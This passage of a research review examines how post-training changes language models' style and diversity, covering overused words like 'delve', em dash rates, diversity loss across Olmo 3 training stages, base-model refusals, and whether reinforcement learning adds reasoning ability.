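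Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its texts, 155 times as often. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "unease" 63 times as often and "palpable" 47 times. The 70B base model's most overused words were "bananas" and "paperback", at about 30 times the human rate. The 8B base model's was "Deborah", largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. A few texts seem to account for the base models' most overused words, whereas the tuned models from OpenAI and Meta overuse several of the same words. Reinhart and colleagues infer that instruction tuning introduced the bias in word choice, and that the training text alone doesn't explain it.

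Even the base models differed somewhat from human writers. All the Llama models, base and tuned, joined clauses with words such as "and" more often than the human writers, and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". Post-training can't have created those habits in the base models. A simple statistical classifier could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the tuned models, its accuracy was typically above 90%.

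### Base models in English and Czech

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček's *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar test of 16 models, using a collection of contemporary British writing. They combined Biber's features into six dimensions, such as how narrative or how abstract a text is. They expressed each model's average shift relative to the variation between the first and second parts of the human texts, because human writers also change style as a text goes on.

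The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human continuations, with an overall shift about as large as the one between the two parts of the human texts. The OpenAI base model davinci-002 also did well, although it shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. Milička and colleagues value this model because OpenAI trained it before chatbot output had spread through the web. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style, which suggests that decoding isn't the main cause.

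Prompts are harder to rule out as a partial cause of the gap between base and chat models. The base models continued the text, but the chat models needed an instruction to write at least 5,000 words in the same style. In one test, Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023. Its style then resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own style under the short instruction, so a prompt can change style a great deal with no change in the weights.

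The researchers could not make the comparison in Czech because neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 produced usable text. The nearest substitute was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text, but it had been through RLHF, and overall it was about as far from human style as the chat version. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, shifted nearly as far from the human texts as the worst models did in English. The finding that base models write more like people therefore rests on the English results, and English makes up most of the training text.

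*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs of news stories written by base models from 2023 and by newer instruction-tuned models. About a third of the human writers' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the base models' and 1% to 4% of the tuned models'. The two groups contained different models and received different prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, but it fits the pattern in the matched tests.

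### The puzzle of "delve"

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious scientific reason. When writing abstracts, GPT-3.5 also used all of them significantly more than human authors did.

They listed several possible causes, which could act together. The words might be common in the pretraining corpus or in the fine-tuning examples. The model's architecture or an algorithm such as the tokenizer might favour them. A request for scientific writing might trigger them. Human raters might prefer answers that contain them. Settings such as the temperature might also contribute.

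Juzek and Ward couldn't inspect OpenAI's training corpus, so they counted how often their 21 words appeared in Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and a collection of mostly news text. GPT-3.5 used the words far more often than any of these sources. They also tested the theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English or another variety of English that OpenAI's raters spoke. They found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common, but most of their samples had only about a million words, which is very few for counting rare words.

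One study tested whether architecture explains the overuse by measuring the per-word uncertainty of Llama 2's base and chat versions on 10,000 human-written abstracts and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. The base model was about equally uncertain on both sets (1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for the rewrites), but the chat model was less uncertain on the rewrites (0.89 against 1.05). Because the two models have the same architecture, the difference suggests that post-training contributes to the overuse. However, the chat model's lower uncertainty could also come from features of GPT-3.5's style other than the overused words.

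In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B Base and Instruct the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Each model produced more than two million words. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the instruction-tuned model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The second increase is less certain because the base model used "nuanced" only once or twice.

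Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves. It also used 28 of the 32 overused words named in earlier research on chatbot vocabulary more than Base did. Most of these 32 words therefore become more common during Llama's post-training, even though researchers first noticed many of them in ChatGPT's writing.

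### Do raters prefer these words?

If human raters prefer these words, preference tuning would make them more common. Juzek and Ward's first experiment on this, with 201 people in India, was inconclusive. Participants showed no significant overall preference, and they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated the word with chatbots.

The second experiment used better materials. Llama Instruct wrote hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and Juzek and Ward removed any that contained notorious words such as "delve". They then chose 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that Instruct favours and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After excluding nearly half of them, mostly for failing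 attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the abstract with more of Instruct's favoured words 52.4% of the time.

That preference is small but statistically significant, and preference tuning can amplify small preferences. If the log odds of a choice equal the difference in reward, as in the model that Zhang and colleagues used for typicality bias, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. At the optimum, training multiplies the ratio between the two abstracts' probabilities by exp(0.096/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. That factor is 2.6 when β = 0.1 and about 15,000 when β = 0.01. "Underscore" became 29 times as common in Llama's text, so a preference of this size could produce that increase if the penalty is weak. But the paired abstracts differed in many words, so the reward for any single word would be smaller.

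"Nuanced" doesn't fit so well, even though it had the largest increase of any word. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put participants off.

The experiment shows that raters could have caused the overuse, but it can't show that Meta's raters did. Llama Instruct had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which Juzek and Ward considered an unlikely cause because no earlier work had linked it to overused words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) has since found such a link in one model. When asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced it to 7%, and reinforcement learning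 to 2%. Two smaller models didn't give this answer at any stage, so the pattern may not be general.

Reward models can have similar preferences, for constructions as well as words. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. The human writers had answered different prompts, which may account for some of the difference. But 53% of the models' uses were correct yet unnecessary, compared with 33% of the human ones. Peng and colleagues then had five reward models compare sentences of the form "not X, but Y" with the same sentences reordered as "Y, not X". Even when the two versions had the same quality score, three of the reward models preferred "not X, but Y" in 73% to 78% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In open models, both SFT and DPO tended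 to make the construction more common.

OpenAI has traced its models' overuse of "goblin" to a particular reward. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of the word rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning with and without such words, and found a reward that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that the supervised fine-tuning data for the later GPT-5.5 also contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The reward finding is stronger evidence than the rater experiment because OpenAI could examine the rewards it had actually used.

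### Em dashes

Post-training can also remove a habit, such as the heavy use of em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve chat models for essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none.

Freeburg argues that chatbots' overuse of em dashes begins in pretraining. Much of the web uses Markdown, which formats plain text with symbols such as # for headings and - for list items. On this theory, base models learn from Markdown to separate ideas with dashes of all kinds, and post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. Another explanation, which Freeburg thinks could also be true, is that training corpora include many digitised books from the 19th century, when the em dash was especially popular.

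The only direct evidence for a tendency in base models comes from one comparison. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruction-tuned version wrote none in 9,241. If both models used dashes at the same rate, all four would still fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time. That figure assumes the dashes are independent, but a text that contains one is probably more likely to contain another, so the evidence that post-training removed them is weak.

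OpenAI hasn't released base versions of its recent models, so Freeburg couldn't test one. GPT-4.1's dashes could therefore come from its pretraining text, its post-training or both. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often ChatGPT uses dashes. That suggests post-training can control their frequency, but doesn't show that post-training caused the overuse.

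It is also unclear how many dashes a model should use. Freeburg's human baseline of eight published essays averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.3 to 17.1. GPT-4o was close to that average at 4.1, but it used very few in Gude and colleagues' news paragraphs. The base Llama model's rate of 0.5 is below the essay average but similar to the rates in samples of two public pretraining corpora, although neither is Llama's own. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) found about 0.4 per 1,000 words in the Pile, which dates from 2020, and 0.7 in the newer Dolma.

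### Thirteen models and two corpora

Mahapatra is one of the few researchers to compare models' style with pretraining text, and reports two results that seem hard to reconcile. In the abstract, Mahapatra describes extreme shifts in instruction-tuned systems, with some features appearing at 169 times their normal frequency, but also reports that base and instruction-tuned models do not differ significantly, and concludes that fine-tuning is not the cause of the shifts.

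The study covers 17 models, including four small ones that Mahapatra trained for a separate experiment. The other 13 are five base models, five instruction-tuned models and three commercial chatbots. Each of these 13 produced 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts for expository essays on topics such as remote work and climate change. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each feature's frequency in a model's texts by its frequency in a corpus sample. The sample came from Dolma for the OLMo models and from the Pile for the rest.

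The extreme shifts are averages over all 13 models, including base models. The figure of 169 is for headings, and almost all of it comes from one model, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which used headings about 2,100 times as often as the Dolma sample. That sample has only roughly a dozen headings in 30 million tokens. Headings are about 800 times as common in the Pile, so the same model's ratio against the Pile would be about 2.6.

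The claim of no difference rests on only four pairs of models. These are their ratios, averaged over the 24 features:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs, the average ratio more than doubled after tuning. The p-values are probably high because the ratios vary so much between features that even a large change in their average could be due to chance. Headings alone contribute 87 of the 104.6 for OLMo. Mahapatra doesn't name the statistical test, but with 24 features this uneven, most tests would be unlikely to detect a real difference. The high p-values are therefore only weak evidence that tuning has no effect.

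Mahapatra attributes the shifts to the prompts, which ask for formal essays, while the corpus contains text of every kind. Headings and lists also tend to lead to more headings and lists, so a small initial increase can grow over a long answer. If this is right, the base models' high ratios don't show that they failed to match their training text, because the measure uses frequencies across the whole corpus rather than frequencies in similar contexts.

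The measured overuse of "delve into" depends heavily on the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, used the phrase at 178 times its rate in the Pile, the highest ratio to a corpus sample of any model tested. The phrase is seven times as common in Dolma, so against that sample the ratio would be about 25. The essay prompts may explain some of the remaining excess. Llama's corpus is also newer than the Pile, so it may contain more chatbot text.

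### When the corpus and the human sample differ

The mix of sources in a corpus can make a model seem to overuse a word even if no stage of training went wrong. Suppose a word occurs 20 times per million words in marketing copy and once per million in everything else, and marketing copy makes up a quarter of the corpus. The word's overall rate is 5.75 per million. A human sample of news and fiction would contain it once per million, so a model that wrote at the corpus's overall rate would seem to use it almost six times too often.

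Matched continuations reduce this problem. Given 500 words of a news article, a good base model should use the word about as often as news articles do, whatever the rest of the corpus contains. The mix of sources also can't by itself explain why Llama Instruct differs from Llama Base, since both were pretrained on the same corpus.

The pretraining corpus may still help to explain which words become overused. If a word were 20 times as common in marketing copy as in news articles, and post-training taught a model to write everything like marketing copy, the word would appear in the model's news articles at 20 times the human rate. Post-training would have caused the change, but the word would be overused only because marketing copy in the corpus used it so often. To work out how much of a word's excess comes from each stage, researchers would need its frequency in the corpus as well as in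 the model's output before and after post-training.

Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o's vocabulary. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of the words it overuses are unremarkable in fiction and stand out only because the model also uses them in other genres. However, models also overuse certain words within fiction. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline and listed the 120 most over-represented words for each. "Flickered" was on the list for 98.5% of the models, and "muttered" and "gaze" were on it for about four in five. Carrying a storytelling style into other genres would not explain why models use these words more often than human fiction does.

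## Is the cause fine-tuning itself or the data used for it?

Researchers have traced the loss of variety to different post-training procedures. In an early study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured variety in both models' next-token predictions and their finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, attributed the loss to SFT. As they fine-tuned models on reasoning tasks, the models' single answers improved, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right soon fell, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that variety in stories fell most steeply during DPO. SFT and DPO did about equal damage to OLMo 2's random choices.

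These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so they may disagree because the effect of a training stage depends on the data used in it. If so, saying that fine-tuning causes models to depart from the statistics of their training text leaves out much of the explanation.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared models that all came from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained it by three routes and released the model from each stage:

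- **Think:** SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning (RLVR).
- **Instruct:** the same three stages, but with SFT examples from more sources, including several GPT models, and without the written-out reasoning.
- **RL-Zero:** reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, in six versions that differ in their rewards and length of training.

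Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions on contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any reasoning text. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

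| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

DPO reduced the variety of answers by 23 percentage points in the Instruct route but only 4 in the Think route, where the answers were already much alike. On the maths dataset GSM8K, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, but the reinforcement learning that followed left them less varied than before DPO. The training stage alone is therefore not enough to predict how the variety of a model's answers will change.

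The Instruct model's 38% loss after SFT is measured against the base model, but that stage started from the Think model after its SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. SFT on the broader data raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. Part of the increase came from mistakes, since accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%. But the correct answers also became more varied, with their average distance rising from 0.060 to 0.098. The same method thus reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another.

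Because of the shared starting point, the comparison also doesn't show what the broader data would have done to the base model. The datasets differ in format as well as number of sources, so breadth may not be what mattered. Both routes finish at about the same level, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when a model loses variety but not how much remains at the end, and that raising the final level would probably take a different algorithm. But the Instruct models had also learned from the two teachers' solutions, so the similar endpoints could still come from the data.

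Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning makes the final answers more alike by having the Think models answer without it. They report that this did not restore variety, and on 12 tasks the final model's score changed by less than 0.06. But their figures for the three summarisation tasks don't fit this conclusion. For summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, winning 13% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38%, so much of the added variety may come from poor summaries.

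All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1. With its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.368 instead of 0.323, so using the same settings for every model probably makes the losses look slightly too small. Because of these settings, the figures also describe the text the models produced, not their full probabilities.

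The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless without SFT and DPO, because most of these models had changed little. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One version that trained for longer on code changed a lot, and solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, far more than the base model. Its programs were as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike. The choice of reward also seems to matter, as the version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety and the shorter-trained code version kept 88%.

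### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's answers usually become more similar when it makes fewer mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. Few users would object to that loss of variety. To separate this loss from a narrowing of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on tasks where a program can check the answer. The table below gives the figures for the base model and the final Instruct model. Its last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

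| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Instruct | Ratio of the falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
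| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of wrong programs, while hardly any of the variety lost on IFEval consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues' estimates of true narrowing range from under 10% for HumanEval to 83% for IFEval.

The variety among correct answers fell on all six tasks. It would have stayed the same if training had only removed wrong answers and left the right ones in their original proportions, as the optimum for RLVR does. The comparison isn't exact, because the base model solves fewer problems, so its correct answers come from an easier set than the Instruct model's do.

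### More varied words, more similar stories

Karouzos and colleagues used three measures besides embedding distance. One counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. Another is an effective count of different answers, similar to Wu and Farnia's. The last uses a classifier to determine whether answers contradict or imply one another.

The measures can give opposite results for the same stories. Between the base model and the final Think model, the phrase score for story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judging by the phrase score alone, post-training made these stories more varied. By the effective count, however, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven different ones, and 16 from the Think model to fewer than three. The contradiction score hardly changed. The judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base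 model's 97% of the time, even though they were less varied in meaning.

Embedding distance can also miss repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity.

### Changing only the examples

The Olmo 3 routes differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of varied data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) changed only the variety of the training data. They fine-tuned copies of a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each divided equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. Another language model then labelled the topics of the stories the fine-tuned models wrote. After ordinary SFT, the range of topics in the output followed the range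 in the training stories. The same happened when they varied the number of personas.

If the fine-tuning examples lack variety, training on more of them should make a model's writing less varied. Springer and colleagues found that models wrote less varied stories when they had seen more instruction examples or predicted new ones better. Among the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. This may be because larger models can fit the fine-tuning data more closely, including its lack of variety.

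Springer and colleagues also found a way to train on narrow examples without losing as much variety. They pretrained models on text with short tags before each passage, giving details such as its topic, place and characters. They tagged the SFT responses too, but excluded the tags from the loss. The model could therefore learn how to write a response on a given topic without being trained to favour the topics in the examples. When answering, it first generated tags and then a response to match. On a measure of story variety, the ordinary 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56. Ordinary SFT on a standard instruction dataset reduced this to 6.88, while the new method gave 8.30 on the same dataset. Accuracy on standard tests was about the same.

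The full effect required the tags to be present in pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the tags only during SFT scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. Even so, the method shows that how much narrowing SFT causes on a given dataset can depend on which parts of the examples the loss covers.

### Training towards human variety

If SFT moves a model towards its examples, fine-tuning a repetitive chat model on answers as varied as people's should make its answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues found this effect when they fine-tuned four chat models on survey answers. Each prompt gave a person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, followed by a multiple-choice question.

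About 3,000 examples were enough to bring the typical ratio of model agreement to human agreement to between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model on every survey. All four models had already been through post-training, so whatever narrowing it had caused on these questions was reversible. The result doesn't show that the models' stories or jokes would also become more varied.

Agreement rates can match even when the answers differ, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's. For example, the smaller Qwen3.5 model had an agreement ratio close to 1 before the extra training, although its answers were far from people's. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before the training, depending on the model and survey, and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards. Raising the temperature could also have lowered a repetitive model's agreement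 rate to the human level, but it can't correct a model that favours the wrong option, because it never changes the order in which the model ranks the options.

The third experiment used programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar two programs were by counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. Before fine-tuning, two Gemma models wrote programs that were 1.04 and 1.64 times as similar to one another as the human programs were. The ratios for two Qwen models were 0.74 and 0.84, so their programs were more varied than the human ones. After fine-tuning on the human programs, all four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00.

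The code results are weaker evidence than the survey results because they cover only outputs that were valid Python. For the larger Qwen model, that was 13.5% of outputs before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. That model also had a reasoning mode on by default, unlike the smaller one, so their starting points aren't strictly comparable.

Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more examples reduced variety, while Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on enough examples brought variety to the human level. These results are compatible because the first study used instruction data, which contain a narrow range of responses, and the second used survey data, which contain the disagreements of thousands of people.

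### Why a small dataset can push either way

Fine-tuning didn't always move models steadily toward the human level. On the General Social Survey, the smaller Qwen model's agreement ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 with small amounts of fine-tuning data before returning to 0.99. Skobelev and colleagues split the error in the coincidence probability C into variance, squared bias and a third term, which helps explain how this can happen.

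The variance arises because any one sample contains too many of some options by chance, and a model that learns from it will favour those options in every answer. The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that simply counts n examples for a single prompt. If the target has N equally common options, that model's answers coincide too often by an average factor of

1 + (N − 1)/n.

With 100 options and 100 examples, two draws coincide about twice as often as they should. With 1,000 examples, they coincide about 10% more often than they should. Networks share what they learn across prompts, so these figures don't apply to them exactly.

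Skobelev and colleagues call the third term, 2 Σ p(x) b(x), alignment. It is positive if the model's average errors b(x) favour options that are common in the target and negative if they favour rare ones. Suppose people open stories with a name 50% of the time, with the weather 30% and with dialogue 20%, so that two openings picked at random are of the same kind with probability 0.38. The table gives the terms for three possible models before any fine-tuning. There is no variance yet because each model is fixed.

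| Model's probabilities (name, weather, dialogue) | Squared bias | Alignment | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.56 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The first model is too varied. The other two are equally repetitive, but one overuses the most common human opening and the other overuses the rarest.

To measure all three terms during training, Skobelev and colleagues needed many runs and a target with known probabilities, so they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages, with 100 runs at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one experiment, the models started from random weights and spread their probability widely. The alignment term was negative throughout. With the smallest datasets, it outweighed the other two terms and the models were too varied, but with most larger datasets, the models were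 too repetitive.

In the other experiment, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, pairs of their outputs matched about 4.5 times as often as pairs drawn from the language. Variance caused most of this excess. The alignment term was negative at that size and positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 examples, where it accounted for at most 31% of the excess. The models' initial preference for common tokens therefore explains only a small part of their repetitiveness after fine-tuning. In both experiments, more data eventually brought the models' variety closer to the language's.

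### When more data is not enough

More data can correct these errors only if the training objective has its optimum at the target. SFT's objective does, but the optimum of preference tuning, π*, can lie elsewhere. Skobelev and colleagues therefore split the error of a preference-tuned model π into two parts:

average C(π) − C(p) = [average C(π) − C(π*)] + [C(π*) − C(p)].

The first part is the model's failure to reach the optimum, which more data and better training can reduce. The second part is the difference between the optimum and human variety, which remains however well the model is trained. In the example of two equally good jokes with a 60/40 split, if people tell the jokes in the same proportions, two people would tell the same one 52% of the time. The strong typicality bias in that example makes the optimum a 92/8 split, so a perfectly trained model asked twice would tell the same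 joke 85% of the time. Collecting more judgements from the same raters wouldn't reduce this repetition, but changing the objective can. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their modified reward increased variety both in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

Saying that fine-tuning caused a habit is therefore only a partial explanation. For SFT, a fuller explanation would identify what in the examples favoured the habit. For preference tuning, it would also need to cover the reward and the penalty. OpenAI's account of the word "goblin" comes closer than most because the company found the reward that favoured the word.

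## How much of a chat model's behaviour was already in the base model?

Some base models often refuse to help with crimes, though many researchers assumed that chatbots learn to do this entirely in post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

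The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Each prompt looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". They used greedy decoding, so the 48% isn't the probability that a base model refuses. If the most likely opening is a refusal with a probability of 30%, greedy decoding produces that refusal every time, even though the other openings have a combined probability of 70%.

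The refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. A comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* reports a test of Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. That is a larger change than post-training made to the average of the original three models.

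Base models don't need chatbot transcripts in their training data to learn to refuse. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web text predates ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Pythia's corpus is older still. But transcripts may influence how a model refuses. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their corpora may well contain some. Their refusals often read like a chatbot's, whereas LLaMA 1's were short and blunt.

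Kissane and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the Gemma and Qwen base models almost stopped them refusing, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two. Removing the direction didn't work in LLaMA 1, so post-training may have changed more there. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma 2, so its age may not explain the difference.

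### Chat data before post-training

Some base models have learned from chat data that their developers added on purpose. Olmo 3's midtraining, the late phase of pretraining on selected text, used about 100 billion tokens from a collection called Dolma 3 Dolmino. Ettinger and colleagues list its contents:

| Material | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27% |
| Synthetic maths | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% |
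| Code from public repositories | 10% |
| Synthetic Python code | 10% |
| Synthetic reasoning traces | 8% |
| Instruction data | 6% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5% |

The synthetic material and the instruction data make up about 58% of the mixture, and chat models wrote much of that 58%. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3 rewrote web pages about maths. Most of the instruction data comes from Flan, which fits existing test questions into templates. But about 1% of the whole mixture comes from the supervised fine-tuning examples for Tulu 3, the recipe used for three of the post-trained models in West and Potts' study.

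Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the base model's training mixture, partly to prepare the model for post-training. In a test on an earlier version of the mixture, these additions raised the base model's average maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. The researchers removed the special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, because models trained with these markers produced them in their answers.

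Chat data also influenced which web pages went into the main corpus. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the quality of each page, and its examples of good text included real conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the highest-scoring pages, so human writing that resembles those examples probably appears more often in the corpus than on the web.

The practice extends beyond Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists Flan among the midtraining data for the previous generation, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on the Dolmino mixture.

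"Base model" can mean a model trained only to predict text, or one that has also never been trained on data written for assistants. Olmo 3's base model fits only the first meaning, because some of the text it learned to predict during midtraining consists of answers written to train assistants. Comparing it with its chat version measures the effect of post-training, but misses any effect that this kind of data had during midtraining.

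### A familiar answer to a changed riddle

Pretraining can also leave a chat model prone to errors. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people change the riddle to make the surgeon explicitly the boy's father, chat models have often still answered that the surgeon is his mother, sometimes even after pointing out the change.

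One hypothesis is that pretraining strengthens every circuit (a group of network parts that work together) that helps to predict the right answer. A model would then learn both a memorised response to the famous riddle and a general ability to work out who is related to whom. It would give the memorised response whenever the wording is close enough to the original, and post-training would fail to suppress this. The wrong answers alone can't confirm the hypothesis, because post-training data may also contain the original riddle.

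If the hypothesis is right, the model errs by applying the frequencies of one context to another. "Mother" is a frequent answer in its corpus after the usual wording, but it's unlikely to be frequent after a text that has just identified the surgeon as the father. The model would therefore be repeating a common pattern from its corpus without reproducing the corpus accurately.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

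Models trained with RLVR solve many more maths problems on the first try than their base models do. They may have learned new methods, or they may just use methods more often that the base model used rarely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second explanation. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

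1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

On maths problems, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base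 model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

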